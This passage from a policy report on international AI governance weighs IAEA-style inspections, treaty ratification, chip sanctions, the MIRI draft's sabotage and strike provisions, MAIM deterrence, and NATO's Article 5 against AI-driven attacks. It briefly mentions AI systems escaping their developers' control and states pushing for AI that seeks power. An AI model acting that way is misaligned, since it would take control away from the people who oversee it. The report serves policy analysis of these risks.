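Critics of the IAEA can point out that it missed Iraq's programme, could not keep North Korea in the treaty and no longer knows where Iran's uranium is. Its defenders can reply that nine states have nuclear weapons today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s.

Inspectors deserve only part of the credit for that. Many governments decided against a bomb because it was expensive or because the United States had promised to defend them. In Iran, sabotage and air strikes also destroyed equipment. But safeguards force a cheating state to build a second, secret set of facilities or to expel the inspectors, which warns other states. North Korea took 13 years to go from its first withdrawal notice to a nuclear test. Iran has no known weapon 24 years after its secret facilities were exposed. The evidence therefore favors the claim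 that the IAEA slowed proliferation over the claim that it failed, though nobody can say how much of the delay it caused.

Whether slowing AI would be enough depends on the treaty's purpose. Wasil thinks an AI agreement should provide time, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years, for research on controlling advanced systems. A regime that only delays violators could do that, but it would not be enough for Scher and colleagues, who think the world cannot allow even one failure.

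### Vetoes, withdrawals and non-parties

Under Article XII.C of its statute, the IAEA's Board "shall report" non-compliance to the Security Council, but ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) notes that the Board decides when. The Board found Iran in breach in June 2025 but put off the report three times before approving it on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Sanctions would then need nine votes in the Council and no veto from a permanent member, and two permanent members, Russia and China, had voted against the referral. In Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility".

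The JCPOA's negotiators anticipated the veto problem and included a "snapback" clause. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result, and the clause could not make them enforce the sanctions. Enforcement would be even harder under an AI treaty, because the United States and China are both permanent members of the Council and the leading AI developers.

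States can also withdraw from the NPT. A state that does so stays responsible for breaches it committed as a member, but the treaty's limits no longer bind it. The NPT's parties have never settled whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid.

A state that never joins a treaty has no duties under it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so they did not violate it when they built nuclear weapons. Other states could refuse to trade with a state that stays out of an AI treaty, but the treaty alone would not give them the right to inspect its data centres.

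### Getting a treaty through the US Senate

After signing a treaty, a state usually has to ratify it, or formally accept it through its own constitutional process, before it is bound by the terms. In the United States, the president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present consent, so 34 can block it if all 100 vote. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 by 74 votes to 26, but two years later only 48 senators voted for the treaty banning all nuclear tests. That treaty is still not in force, thirty years after states began signing it, because 44 named countries must ratify it and several, including the United States and China, have not. An AI treaty with the same rule would let any one of the named countries stop it from taking effect.

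A president can avoid the two-thirds Senate vote by making an executive agreement, either alone or with a simple majority in both houses of Congress. Such an agreement can bind the country under international law, but the next president can easily abandon one that rests on presidential authority alone. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement this way in 2016, then left, rejoined and left again. The Iran nuclear deal (JCPOA) was weaker still, because the Obama administration treated it as a political commitment. Ratification offers only limited protection, since presidents have also withdrawn from Senate-approved treaties, such as the one banning intermediate-range missiles.

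An executive agreement on AI would probably be enough to exchange information or set up a hotline. It would not be enough for the MIRI draft treaty, because a president cannot make private research a crime by signing an agreement with China. Congress would have to pass laws on training runs, chips and research whichever kind of agreement the president chose.

### Sanctions and the denial of chips

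A few countries control the supply of advanced chips, which gives AI proposals a means of pressure that the IAEA lacks. Belfield would withhold those chips from states that break his agency's rules. Scher and colleagues go further by banning the sale of AI chips to non-parties and requiring the technical body's authorisation before a party sells a non-party other advanced chips. "Advanced" here means chips at least as fine as the 28-nanometre generation, which manufacturers introduced around 2011. Phones, laptops and many cars contain such chips, so a state outside the treaty would need the coalition's permission to import the parts for much of its electronics industry.

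Non-parties could still rent AI chips located in member states, under supervision. If that proved too generous, Scher and colleagues suggest cutting off remote access to the chips or even to existing AI models. This would put heavy pressure on a country such as Brazil, but much less on one that makes its own chips. The pressure would also weaken over time if excluded states built their own chip industries.

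The draft treaty's Executive Council could respond to a breach by demanding more monitoring, ordering the state to give up AI hardware or calling for sanctions. A state accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for a similar reply. If the council ordered a challenge inspection, the state would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council acts by consensus, so it shares the Security Council's main weakness. The United States and China, the two states whose compliance matters most, could each block a finding that they were in breach.

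Leaving would be harder than leaving the NPT. A state would have to give twelve months' notice and, in that time, hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines or make them permanently unusable. A government leaving to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to ignore that duty. Scher and colleagues therefore mention stronger options, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips, or chips that need licences from several countries to keep running. Either option would work without the departing state's cooperation, but would also let a rival disable hospitals' and banks' computers during an unrelated crisis. A hacker might also find the switch.

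As a last resort, Article XII of the draft allows "Protective Actions" against members, former members and non-parties alike. A party with credible evidence of a forbidden project could sabotage it by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat had ended, and it could not annex territory or use the action to change a government. Other parties would promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council would review the action afterwards, but the attacking state would not need its prior approval, so China or the United States could not block the action with a veto. Using this last resort against either country would mean attacking a nuclear power.

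### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists expect the threat of sabotage to restrain states even without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

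Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that builds superintelligence may dominate all others if it controls the system, and puts everyone at risk if it loses control. Other states therefore have a reason to disrupt the project, first by covertly degrading its training runs and, in the extreme case, by striking its data centres. Each state expects this response and so holds back from trying to build superintelligence. In their view, the major AI powers are already in this position. To keep the situation stable, they want states to agree on clear steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities and let others see what happens inside them.

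MAIM has advantages over a treaty because it needs no Senate vote, applies to states that never joined any agreement, and relies on self-interest instead of trust. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* calls the wider strategy the "most implementable approach yet" and urges policymakers to adopt it.

Whether the threat is believable depends on a calculation that each government has to make. Sabotage is worthwhile for a rival only if

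q × p × L > C

where q is the chance that the attack works, p is the chance that the project would otherwise lead to domination or disaster, L is the loss that would follow, and C is the expected cost of attacking, including the risk of war. A government that puts p at 50 percent might attack, while one that puts it near zero would not. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that foreign governments may fear a decisive American advantage, and be tempted into preventive conflict, even while the technical possibility remains deeply uncertain. But they may also dismiss the danger until it is too late. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes this objection: MAIM works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it, and there may always be someone who hasn't heard.

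MAIM requires harder judgements from governments than nuclear deterrence does. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an unmistakable attack, whereas a state practising MAIM has to recognise a dangerous project before it succeeds. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, say that stability requires each side to see the other's projects well enough and to be able to disrupt them. They are hopeful that states could improve both abilities. Seeing rival projects is already difficult, as the search for hidden data centres shows, and better algorithms would make it harder. *Against racing to AGI* therefore says that any such regime would probably be temporary. It also warns that states under constant threat would want AI systems that strongly favour their own side and police rivals, which might make the systems more inclined to seek power.

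Governments also have good reasons to prevent the sabotage that MAIM relies on. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes that the United States threaten sanctions and diplomatic consequences against any state that steals American models or attacks AI infrastructure. If that worked, it would weaken a rival's threat to stop an American project. There is also a historical reason to doubt MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

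Attacks could also spread beyond data centres. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. MAIM seems most useful as a backup to an agreement that lets each side see the other's projects. Scher and colleagues treat it roughly this way, calling deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement".

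### Would the UN Charter allow it?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other, with two accepted exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and under Article 51 a state can defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers would extend self-defence to an attack that is about to begin, but far fewer would extend it to a danger that might arise later. Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51 and argue that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action. But a training run is not an attack, and the people conducting it may believe that their system will be safe.

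The closest precedent counts against preventive strikes. When Israel bombed Osirak in 1981, it claimed self-defence against a future Iraqi bomb, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The strike also failed to end Iraq's programme, and much of the secret enrichment work came afterwards. More recent strikes on Iran are weak evidence that states now tolerate preventive force, because the United States took part in them and could have vetoed any condemnation. According to Tabnak, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi told the agency's Board that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the Charter.

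Consent could help make an attack on a member lawful, because a state that ratified the MIRI draft would accept in advance that others might act against a forbidden project on its territory. Even that is uncertain, since the UN Charter overrides any conflicting treaty. Article XII of the draft could not make an attack on a non-party lawful, because that state would not have consented.

The Charter also bans threats of force, so under MAIM a published escalation ladder that ended in missile strikes would be legally doubtful even if nobody ever fired. Covert cyber sabotage is harder to classify, because corrupting a training run without physical damage might not count as force but could still violate the target's sovereignty. A government that expected human extinction would probably attack regardless of the law. But if the attack was plainly illegal, its allies would be less likely to help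 and the target's allies more likely to retaliate.

### Brundage's argument from Iran

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, supports an IAEA for AI and thinks chips are easier to monitor than nuclear material. But in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, written during the first strikes on Iran, he argues that such an agency would not be enough to prevent international crises.

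He thinks an AI agency would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for reporting facts without taking sides. The IAEA largely had both in Iran, and few people doubted its main conclusions, yet "bombs are still falling". An agency can establish what a state is doing, but it cannot make that state want to comply or tell other states how to respond if it doesn't.

States can also agree on most of the facts but not on the one that matters most. In 2025 the United States and Israel seemed to agree on how much uranium Iran had enriched, but not on whether it had decided to build a weapon. Brundage calls this a "last mile" problem and expects AI to have its own versions. Inspectors might be able to track the ten largest data centres but not the thousand largest. They might also miss that a company had switched off a safety feature because it was slowing an effort to automate AI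 research.

Brundage partly agrees with the objection that diplomacy failed in Iran and the inspectorate did its job, since he thinks the JCPOA might have prevented the crisis had it survived. This still supports his point, because inspectors could not supply the missing political settlement. The problem looks worse now than when he wrote. The strikes ended most of the inspections, and Iran now accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for attacks. An AI power might likewise refuse to reveal where its data centres are if it thought the information could be used to choose targets.

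### Diplomacy and the pace of AI

The JCPOA was meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that others would have time to respond. Nobody yet knows how long this "breakout time" would be for AI. Brundage says it might be hours, minutes or even seconds for some changes, but that the most dangerous activities might take months.

The table shows how long several diplomatic steps took and how much the compute needed for a given AI capability would fall in that time, assuming the threefold yearly reduction that Scher and colleagues cite.

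| Diplomatic step | Time taken | Fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| From the finding against Iran in 2025 to its referral to the Security Council | 15 months | 4 times |
| From the interim nuclear deal with Iran in 2013 to the JCPOA | 20 months | 6 times |
| From the start of the inquiry into Iran's uranium traces to the finding | About 7 years | About 2,000 times |
| Intermittent talks on the START treaty | 9 years | About 20,000 times |

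The trend may not last nine years, and the JCPOA shows that negotiators can move faster when both sides want a deal. But even a delay as short as the one in referring Iran would leave a compute threshold four times too high.

The deadlines in the MIRI draft are much closer to the pace of AI, but may still be too slow in some cases. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, while the state was still preparing its explanation. With today's algorithms, such a run would be illegal but probably not catastrophic, because developers have already trained many larger models. The low limit gives governments some time to respond, but they will have less as algorithms improve.

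An AI treaty could avoid months of argument over whether to act by settling the first penalties in advance. Chip exports to a state could stop automatically if it refused an inspection, much as the snapback clause restored sanctions on Iran, and resume only when the other parties agreed. But stopping exports would have little effect on a state that already had all the chips it needed.

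## Could the North Atlantic Treaty be extended to advanced AI?

Extending the North Atlantic Treaty to AI might look quicker than negotiating a new agreement, because the treaty is already in force and NATO has a council that can meet at any time. No government or scholar appears to have published a draft of such an extension. Without amending the treaty, the allies could declare that an attack carried out with AI may trigger collective defence, but the present text gives them no way to make each other limit the training of AI models.

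### What the allies have promised each other

NATO's *North Atlantic Treaty* dates from April 1949 and has fourteen short articles. In Article 3, the allies undertake to build up their "individual and collective capacity to resist armed attack" through their own efforts and by helping one another. This article is the basis for NATO's work on resilience, which is a country's ability to keep its government, services and infrastructure working during an attack or another crisis.

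Article 4 has the lowest threshold. The allies must consult whenever any one of them believes that the territory, independence or security of an ally is under threat. The article does not require an attack, or that the threat come from outside NATO. Norway could therefore ask for talks about a Chinese superintelligence project, or even about an American one. The other allies would have to take part, but Article 4 does not commit them to do anything afterwards.

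Under Article 5, the allies treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all, and each must help the victim. Each ally chooses its own form of help, taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". One government might send troops while another sends engineers or money. According to *NATO's Response to Aggression*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, the United States worded the article carefully so that an aggressive European ally could not drag it into a war. The allies have invoked Article 5 only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and their help included surveillance aircraft that patrolled American airspace.

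Extending the treaty to AI would still let each ally choose how to respond. Suppose the allies agreed that a cyber attack by AI agents on Estonia's power grid had triggered Article 5. Estonia could expect some help from every ally, but none would have promised to strike back, to stop selling chips to the attacker, or even to switch off a model from its own country that the attacker was using.

The allies also cannot use their treaty to expand the right to use force. Article 5 is based on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, and Article 7 does not change the allies' duties under the Charter, so the Charter's limits on preventive strikes apply to NATO too.

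Article 6 defines the area the treaty covers as the allies' territory in Europe and North America, all of Turkey, and allied islands in the North Atlantic north of the Tropic of Cancer. It also covers allied forces, ships and aircraft in or over those places, the Mediterranean, and the North Atlantic north of the same line. Hawaii is outside this area, as is Taiwan, where most AI chips come from. Any data centre that an American company built in the Gulf would also be outside it.

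New members have to be European. Article 10 allows the allies, if they all agree, to invite "any other European State" that can contribute to the security of the North Atlantic area. Japan and South Korea, which both control important parts of the chip supply chain, could not join unless the allies changed this article.

Article 11 requires each ally to ratify the treaty and carry it out according to its own constitution. An American president who wants to respond to an attack under Article 5 therefore still has to respect the powers of Congress.

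Since 1959, when the treaty had been in force for ten years, Article 12 has allowed any ally to request a review of it. The allies would then consider "the factors then affecting peace and security in the North Atlantic area", which could plausibly include advanced AI. The article provides only for consultation, and the treaty, unlike the NPT, has no amendment procedure. General treaty law would therefore apply, under which a state is not bound by an amendment it has not accepted.

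### Changing the text

The allies have previously changed the area the treaty covers. Greece and Turkey formally renewed their request for membership in May 1951, but most of Turkey is in Asia, outside the area that Article 6 then covered. On 17 October, representatives of the twelve allies adopted a protocol to solve this. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records that it changed both the territories and the forces covered by Article 6. The new wording added Turkey's territory and the Mediterranean.

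The protocol, which NATO has published in full, could enter into force only when every existing ally had told the US government that it accepted. It took effect on 15 February 1952, less than four months after its adoption, according to an archived record of the *Protocol to the North Atlantic Treaty*. The protocols admitting West Germany and Spain also revised the territory the treaty covered, according to a note in *The North Atlantic Treaty, April 4, 1949* (1999), a reprint of the treaty.

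The same procedure would be slower now. NATO has 32 members, and in the United States an amendment would normally need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Sweden's accession, which also required every ally's acceptance, took 20 months from the signing of its protocol in 2022 because Turkey and Hungary delayed it. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that developers need, so an amendment with a fixed compute threshold could be badly out of date before it took effect.

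### Agreeing on what the text means

The allies can also agree to reinterpret the treaty's existing text. In January 1963, after Algeria became independent, the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main decision-making body, noted that the clauses on France's Algerian departments had stopped applying the previous July. Those clauses are still in Article 6.

Since 2014 the allies have used summit declarations to widen the range of attacks that might trigger Article 5. At that year's Wales summit, they affirmed that cyber defence is "part of NATO's core task of collective defence", reasoning that a cyber attack could harm a modern society as much as a conventional one. The Council would decide "on a case-by-case basis" when a cyber attack warranted invoking Article 5. Each ally remained responsible for protecting its national networks.

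In 2016 the allies added hybrid attacks, which combine military and non-military methods such as sabotage, disinformation and economic pressure. NATO's *Countering hybrid threats* (2026) confirms that these could lead the allies to invoke Article 5, but gives the targeted country the main responsibility for responding. By 2018 the leaders had stated that the Council could invoke the article "as in the case of armed attack", in a passage quoted by NATO's lessons-learned centre, JALLC. This could mean that a hybrid campaign can amount to an armed attack, which fits the treaty, or that the Council can invoke Article 5 without an armed attack, which would conflict with it.

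NATO leaders made a similar declaration about space three years later. According to the defence publisher Janes, they meant attacks "to, from, or within" space. NATO's *Brussels Summit Communiqué* (2021) states, "Such attacks could lead to the invocation of Article 5." This arguably stretches the treaty further than the declaration on cyber attacks, because a satellite in orbit is not in Europe or North America. The allies could answer that an attack in orbit may do its damage on the ground, for example by disabling navigation or communications.

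In all three cases, the leaders said that Article 5 might apply but left the decision for later. That decision requires consensus, the Canadian diplomat David Angell told his country's defence committee (openparliament.ca). A single ally could therefore stop NATO from invoking Article 5, although the others could still help the victim under the UN Charter.

Declarations are much faster than amendments because they need no parliamentary vote, and leaders can revise them at the next summit. General treaty law also gives weight to what all the parties later agree a text means. But there are limits to what governments can add through interpretation. NATO's Strategic Concept of 1999 provided for missions beyond collective defence, and a party in the German parliament complained that this amounted to an amendment without parliament's consent. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected the complaint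 in 2001. It found that the document had developed the treaty without amending it, but held that the government could not go beyond the programme that parliament had approved. A declaration on cyber attacks by AI agents would probably stay within that limit, but one requiring allies to admit inspectors to their data centres probably would not.

### What NATO has adopted on AI

NATO's own AI policy concerns military use. In its 2021 strategy, NATO set out four aims: to encourage responsible use of AI for defence, to speed up its adoption, to protect allied AI, and to guard against malicious use by others. The allies also accepted six principles for the AI applications they develop or consider deploying in defence:

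- lawfulness
- responsibility and accountability
- explainability and traceability
- reliability
- governability
- bias mitigation

Governability comes closest to addressing the concerns behind the AI treaty proposals. It requires people to be able to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. This could matter greatly for an autonomous weapon or a military planning system. But a company training a civilian model would have no duty under these principles, even if the model were far more capable than anything its country's armed forces used.

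The 2024 revision mentions frontier models, which NATO describes as multi-purpose and able to perform complex tasks. It recognises "significant" safety concerns, especially in military use, and calls for shared ways to test AI systems, using test centres linked to DIANA, the alliance's innovation accelerator. It also calls for NATO to learn more about public and private AI safety bodies, but says the alliance should use generative AI, where applicable, "as soon as possible". Neither version mentions Article 5, sets a compute threshold or provides for inspections of AI companies.

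The latest summit did not change this. In NATO's *Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026), issued on 8 July, the leaders reaffirmed Article 5 but did not connect it with AI. They mentioned AI only once, saying they were "adopting powerful AI models" in the same sentence as a plan for a shared "warfighting cloud". A summary by NATO (2026) adds that they endorsed an Innovation Scale-Up Package to promote innovation and the adoption of new technology. The lack of a link between AI and Article 5 is weak evidence of what the allies think, because the declaration was very short. *Don't Look Back in Ankara* (2026), a Dublin City University blog post, counts only six clauses, compared with nearly forty in 2024.

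### Four purposes of an extension

An extension could serve at least four purposes, and the legal answer is different for each. This division is the report's own and is based on what the allies would have to change.

| Purpose | Relevant articles | What interpretation would allow | What would need an amendment or a separate treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering attacks made with AI | 5 and 6 | A declaration like the one on cyber attacks | Collective defence against harm that is not an armed attack |
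| Protecting AI laboratories and data centres | 3, 5 and 6 | Shared security goals that each ally applies at home | Compulsory security standards, or protection for sites outside the treaty area |
| Sharing frontier models among allies | 2 and 3 | Voluntary access and joint projects | A duty to share |
| Limiting or inspecting what allies build | 4 and 9 | Consultation and voluntary testing | Any compulsory limit or inspection |

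### Attacks made with AI

The allies might not need to do anything to extend the treaty to attacks that use AI, because Article 5 does not list weapons. If a state fired missiles at an ally, it would make no legal difference whether an officer or an AI system had chosen the targets. A cyber attack carried out by AI agents is still a cyber attack, so the 2014 declaration already applies to it.

A new declaration could still be useful as a warning to potential attackers that they will not escape collective defence by using AI agents, and as a reason for NATO's planners to prepare. The leaders could copy the 2014 formula almost word for word, with the Council again deciding case by case. This would leave open how severe an attack must be and how the allies would establish who was responsible, as the formula already does for other cyber attacks.

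The allies would need to amend the treaty for Article 5 to cover dangers that are not attacks. One example is a foreign company that loses control of a model, which then damages hospitals in several allied countries although no one intended harm. Another is a rival's training run that has not yet harmed anyone. Any ally could raise either case under Article 4 today. The UN Charter's limits on force would still apply after an amendment.

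### Laboratories and data centres

A missile strike on a data centre in Virginia would be an attack on American territory, even if a private company owned the building. Articles 5 and 6 therefore already protect AI facilities in the treaty area against the most obvious kind of attack. The allies would have to amend the treaty to cover a site in the Gulf or a chip factory in Taiwan, and some would be reluctant to risk war so far away.

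Theft and covert sabotage are more likely than missile attacks, and Article 3 is a better basis for dealing with them. In NATO's *Strengthened Resilience Commitment* (2021), the leaders tied their work on resilience to that article and promised to make critical infrastructure and key industries more resilient, secure supply chains, and protect technology and intellectual property. The allies could apply this to AI by agreeing that frontier laboratories and large data centres are critical and adopting a common level of security for them.

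This approach is weak because each ally sets its own resilience goals and decides how to meet them. If a government let its companies store a frontier model's weights carelessly, NATO could advise it but not force it to act. Belfield's highest security level, which should withstand an attack by a state, would be expensive, and a company might well refuse to pay for it unless national law required it. A compulsory standard across the alliance would need a new legal commitment.

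Better protection would also affect the balance that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, in which each power holds back because it expects rivals to sabotage a dangerous project. A clear statement that Article 5 covers data centres would make attacking one riskier. This would help if the main danger is a hostile state attacking a harmless project, but if the main danger is that an allied laboratory builds something it cannot control, it would deter the only outsiders able to stop the project.

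### Sharing frontier models

Nothing in the treaty prevents the allies from sharing AI models. The allies commit to "mutual aid" in Article 3 and to encouraging economic collaboration in Article 2. A government could therefore give the others access to a model for cyber defence without any amendment to the treaty.

NATO's nuclear arrangements suggest how this might work. The 2021 communiqué states that the alliance's deterrence relies partly on American nuclear weapons in Europe, and on capabilities and infrastructure provided by other allies. The United States keeps custody of the weapons. In an equivalent for AI, American-controlled servers in Europe would run a frontier model for allied governments, which could use it but would never hold a copy of the weights. This would reduce the risk of theft, but the allies would lose access to the model if the United States withdrew it. Giving each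 government its own copy would remove that dependence but create many more targets for theft.

The alliance needs some arrangement because its members' technical capacity is so uneven. Herzog and Kunertova (2024), in *NATO and Emerging Technologies*, report that the United States spends several times as much on emerging technology each year as all of Europe. They think NATO could help close the gap by sharing expertise and organising joint development, as it has done for precision-guided munitions and helicopters. But they found that the allies disagree about China and that many of NATO's procedures would need an overhaul. Their study deals with military innovation in general, so it does not show whether a company would agree to share its best model.

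"Mutual aid" does not oblige the United States to hand over any particular system. Missile defence is likewise "based on voluntary national contributions", according to the 2021 communiqué. Allies that wanted a guaranteed right to frontier models would have to negotiate one, and an agreement between the interested governments would be easier to reach than an amendment that all 32 allies had to accept.

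### Limits on the allies themselves

A limit on AI development would be the hardest extension to fit into the treaty. Article 3 commits the allies to develop their capacity to resist attack. Many governments would count frontier AI as part of that capacity, so a rule against training such systems would conflict with that commitment. The allies could argue that an uncontrollable system does not add to their defences, but they would need to write that into a new agreement.

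NATO also has little experience of this role. The 2021 communiqué notes that the organisation "is not itself party to any arms control agreement", although the allies use it to discuss arms control with each other. They could use it to discuss AI in the same way. Article 9 lets the Council set up subsidiary bodies, so the Council could create an office to test models that governments or companies volunteered. The test centres in the 2024 strategy might supply some of the staff, but their job is to check AI systems for military use, and they would have no right to enter a laboratory and examine a training run.

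Allies have accepted arms limits and inspection by other allies before, but under a separate treaty. When West Germany prepared to join NATO in 1954, it promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. The promise was part of the protocols that created the Western European Union, a smaller defence organisation with its own agency to check armaments. But West Germany was regaining its sovereignty and wanted to join NATO, so the other allies had leverage over it that they do not have over the United States today.

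Even if the United States agreed to a limit that applied only within NATO, China would be free to continue. The allies would probably want China in any such agreement, so they would have to negotiate it outside NATO.

Joining a wider AI treaty could create another legal problem under Article 8, which bars the allies from making international commitments that conflict with the North Atlantic Treaty. Parties to the MIRI draft would promise not to retaliate when another party attacks a forbidden AI project. If China bombed such a project in Texas, America's allies would have promised to help the United States under the North Atlantic Treaty and not to retaliate against China under the AI treaty. The allies could reconcile these promises by limiting their help to rescue teams and repairs, or by arguing that a strike to which the United States had consented in advance is not an armed attack. It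 would be much safer to settle the question in the text beforehand.

### A treaty against war itself

Carayannis and Draper propose a Universal Global Peace Treaty, which would try to reduce the danger from a militarised superintelligence by constraining war between states. NATO's members, by contrast, promise to defend each other if war comes.

The idea is attractive because it would include rivals such as the United States and China, which an extension of NATO's treaty could not do, and because its basic promise would not depend on finding hidden chips or agreeing on a compute threshold. A government less afraid of attack would also have less reason to rush a dangerous system into military service.

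Nearly all states have already promised in the UN Charter not to use force against each other, and some have broken that promise. A peace treaty that repeated the promise would help only if states had new reasons to keep it. States would also find it hard to trust a rival's peaceful intentions while it was building a system that might give it overwhelming military power. And the treaty would do little if a laboratory in a country at peace lost control of its system.

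## Could an attack by an AI system trigger collective defence?

An attack by an AI system could trigger Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty if it passed the same legal test as any other attack. The harm must be serious enough to count as an armed attack, the allies must establish who is responsible, and force must be a necessary and proportionate response. This test is largely untried for cyber attacks. France observed in 2019 that no state had yet classed a cyber attack against it as an armed attack, according to *Self-defence*, a collection of national positions in the Cyber Law Toolkit.

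### How much harm is enough?

The leading case is the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and argued that it was defending El Salvador and other countries in the region. The Court rejected this argument and held that only the "most grave forms" of force are armed attacks, and that their "scale and effects" distinguish them from lesser incidents. Supplying weapons to rebels did not reach that level. The Court also held that a state cannot use force in another's defence unless the victim has declared itself under attack and asked for help. If AI agents attacked Latvia, the other allies would therefore need a request from Latvia before using force to defend it.

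The judges had soldiers and armed bands in mind. For cyber attacks, governments often draw on the Tallinn Manual, which a group of legal experts wrote in a project launched by NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn after cyber attacks disrupted Estonia in 2007. The second edition appeared in 2017. The manual is not legally binding, but Schmitt, who edited it, and Pakkam (2024) find in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* that every state that has addressed the question judges a cyber operation by its consequences, as the manual does.

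Several governments have given examples of what might qualify. Norway mentions a cyber operation that makes an aircraft crash, and New Zealand describes one that disables a nuclear reactor's cooling and causes deaths and serious damage. Singapore's example is a long outage of critical infrastructure. Attacks that kill nobody and break nothing are more contentious. France would count considerable economic damage, while the Netherlands warns that there is no international consensus on such cases. The legal scholar Yoram Dinstein doubted that financial losses alone would be enough, unless the victim's whole economy was close to collapse.

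The United States has a lower threshold for self-defence than its allies. It holds that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence, and Schmitt and Pakkam found no other state that publicly takes this view of cyber operations. After a moderately serious attack, the United States might consider itself entitled to use force when most of its allies did not.

### Adding small attacks together

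A single cyber operation seldom does enough damage to count as an armed attack, so it matters whether a victim may count several together. The Tallinn Manual would allow this if the operations are related, come from one attacker or from attackers working together, and jointly reach the necessary scale. France and Singapore agree. NATO's leaders also accepted at their 2023 Vilnius summit that a "cumulative set" of malicious cyber activities could amount to an armed attack.

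This doctrine is especially relevant to AI agents because one operator can run hundreds of them at once. If an intelligence service sent 500 agents to disrupt 500 clinics, the victim state could probably treat the result as one attack. If 500 unconnected criminals each misused the same commercial model to disrupt a clinic, the victim state could not add the incidents together, even if the harm were just as great, because the attackers would share only their software.

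In the Lieber Institute's *The “Aggregated” Accumulation of Events Doctrine* (2026), Paul Ducheine, a brigadier general at the NATO Defense College, proposes extending the doctrine. He imagines three incidents on one day in 2031. A corrupted phone update disables mobile payments and leads to riots; ransomware stops trains across Europe and a runaway train causes a fatal collision; and saboteurs cut the power in Stockholm. The evidence points to Belarusian computers, a Chechen hacking group with ties to Russian intelligence, and operatives with Russian and Belarusian diplomatic credentials. None of the incidents would be likely to count as an armed attack by itself, but Ducheine would let the allies assess them together, combining the damage even though the victims and attackers differ.

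Ducheine's approach would make it harder for states to escape Article 5 by dividing an attack among several countries and groups. But the allies might then use force against a state that had played only a small part. He would require credible evidence that the attackers were working together, which he concedes may be hard to find. In *NATO Self-Defense*, Kumar, Brown and colleagues report a wider concern that the allies could combine any number of minor incidents and call the total an armed attack.

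### Who is responsible?

Attribution means finding that an act is the act of a particular state. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for the acts of its own organs, such as its army and intelligence services. It is also responsible for the acts of private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for private acts it later adopts as its own. It is not responsible for a company's acts simply because the company is on its territory. In the Nicaragua case, the Court found that American money and training did not make the contras' abuses the acts of the United States, because the United States did not have effective control over the operations. By that standard, a government grant to an AI laboratory would not make the government responsible for everything the laboratory's agents did.

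States disagree about whether a victim may use force in self-defence against a private group when no state is responsible. Brazil says it may not. France takes the same view in principle, but made an exception for its strikes on Islamic State in Syria because the group resembled a state. Germany and Denmark accept self-defence against private groups in some circumstances. The Tallinn Manual's experts were also divided. The allies have invoked Article 5 once, after al-Qaeda's attacks of September 2001. That precedent supports the German and Danish view, but it is not clear-cut because the Taliban government in Afghanistan was sheltering al-Qaeda.

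Proving who launched an attack may be harder than settling the law. Attackers can work through proxies or plant false clues, so Kumar and colleagues want the allies to build a shared system for attributing attacks. If AI agents carried out the attack, investigators might soon identify the company that built the model but still not know who instructed the agents, or whether anyone did.

### Would force be necessary?

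A state may use force in self-defence only if milder measures would not stop the attack, and only as much force as it needs to stop it. The response does not have to be of the same kind as the attack, so a state could answer a deadly cyber attack with missiles. But if engineers can block the AI agents, or the company running them can switch them off, the victim does not need to bomb a data centre.

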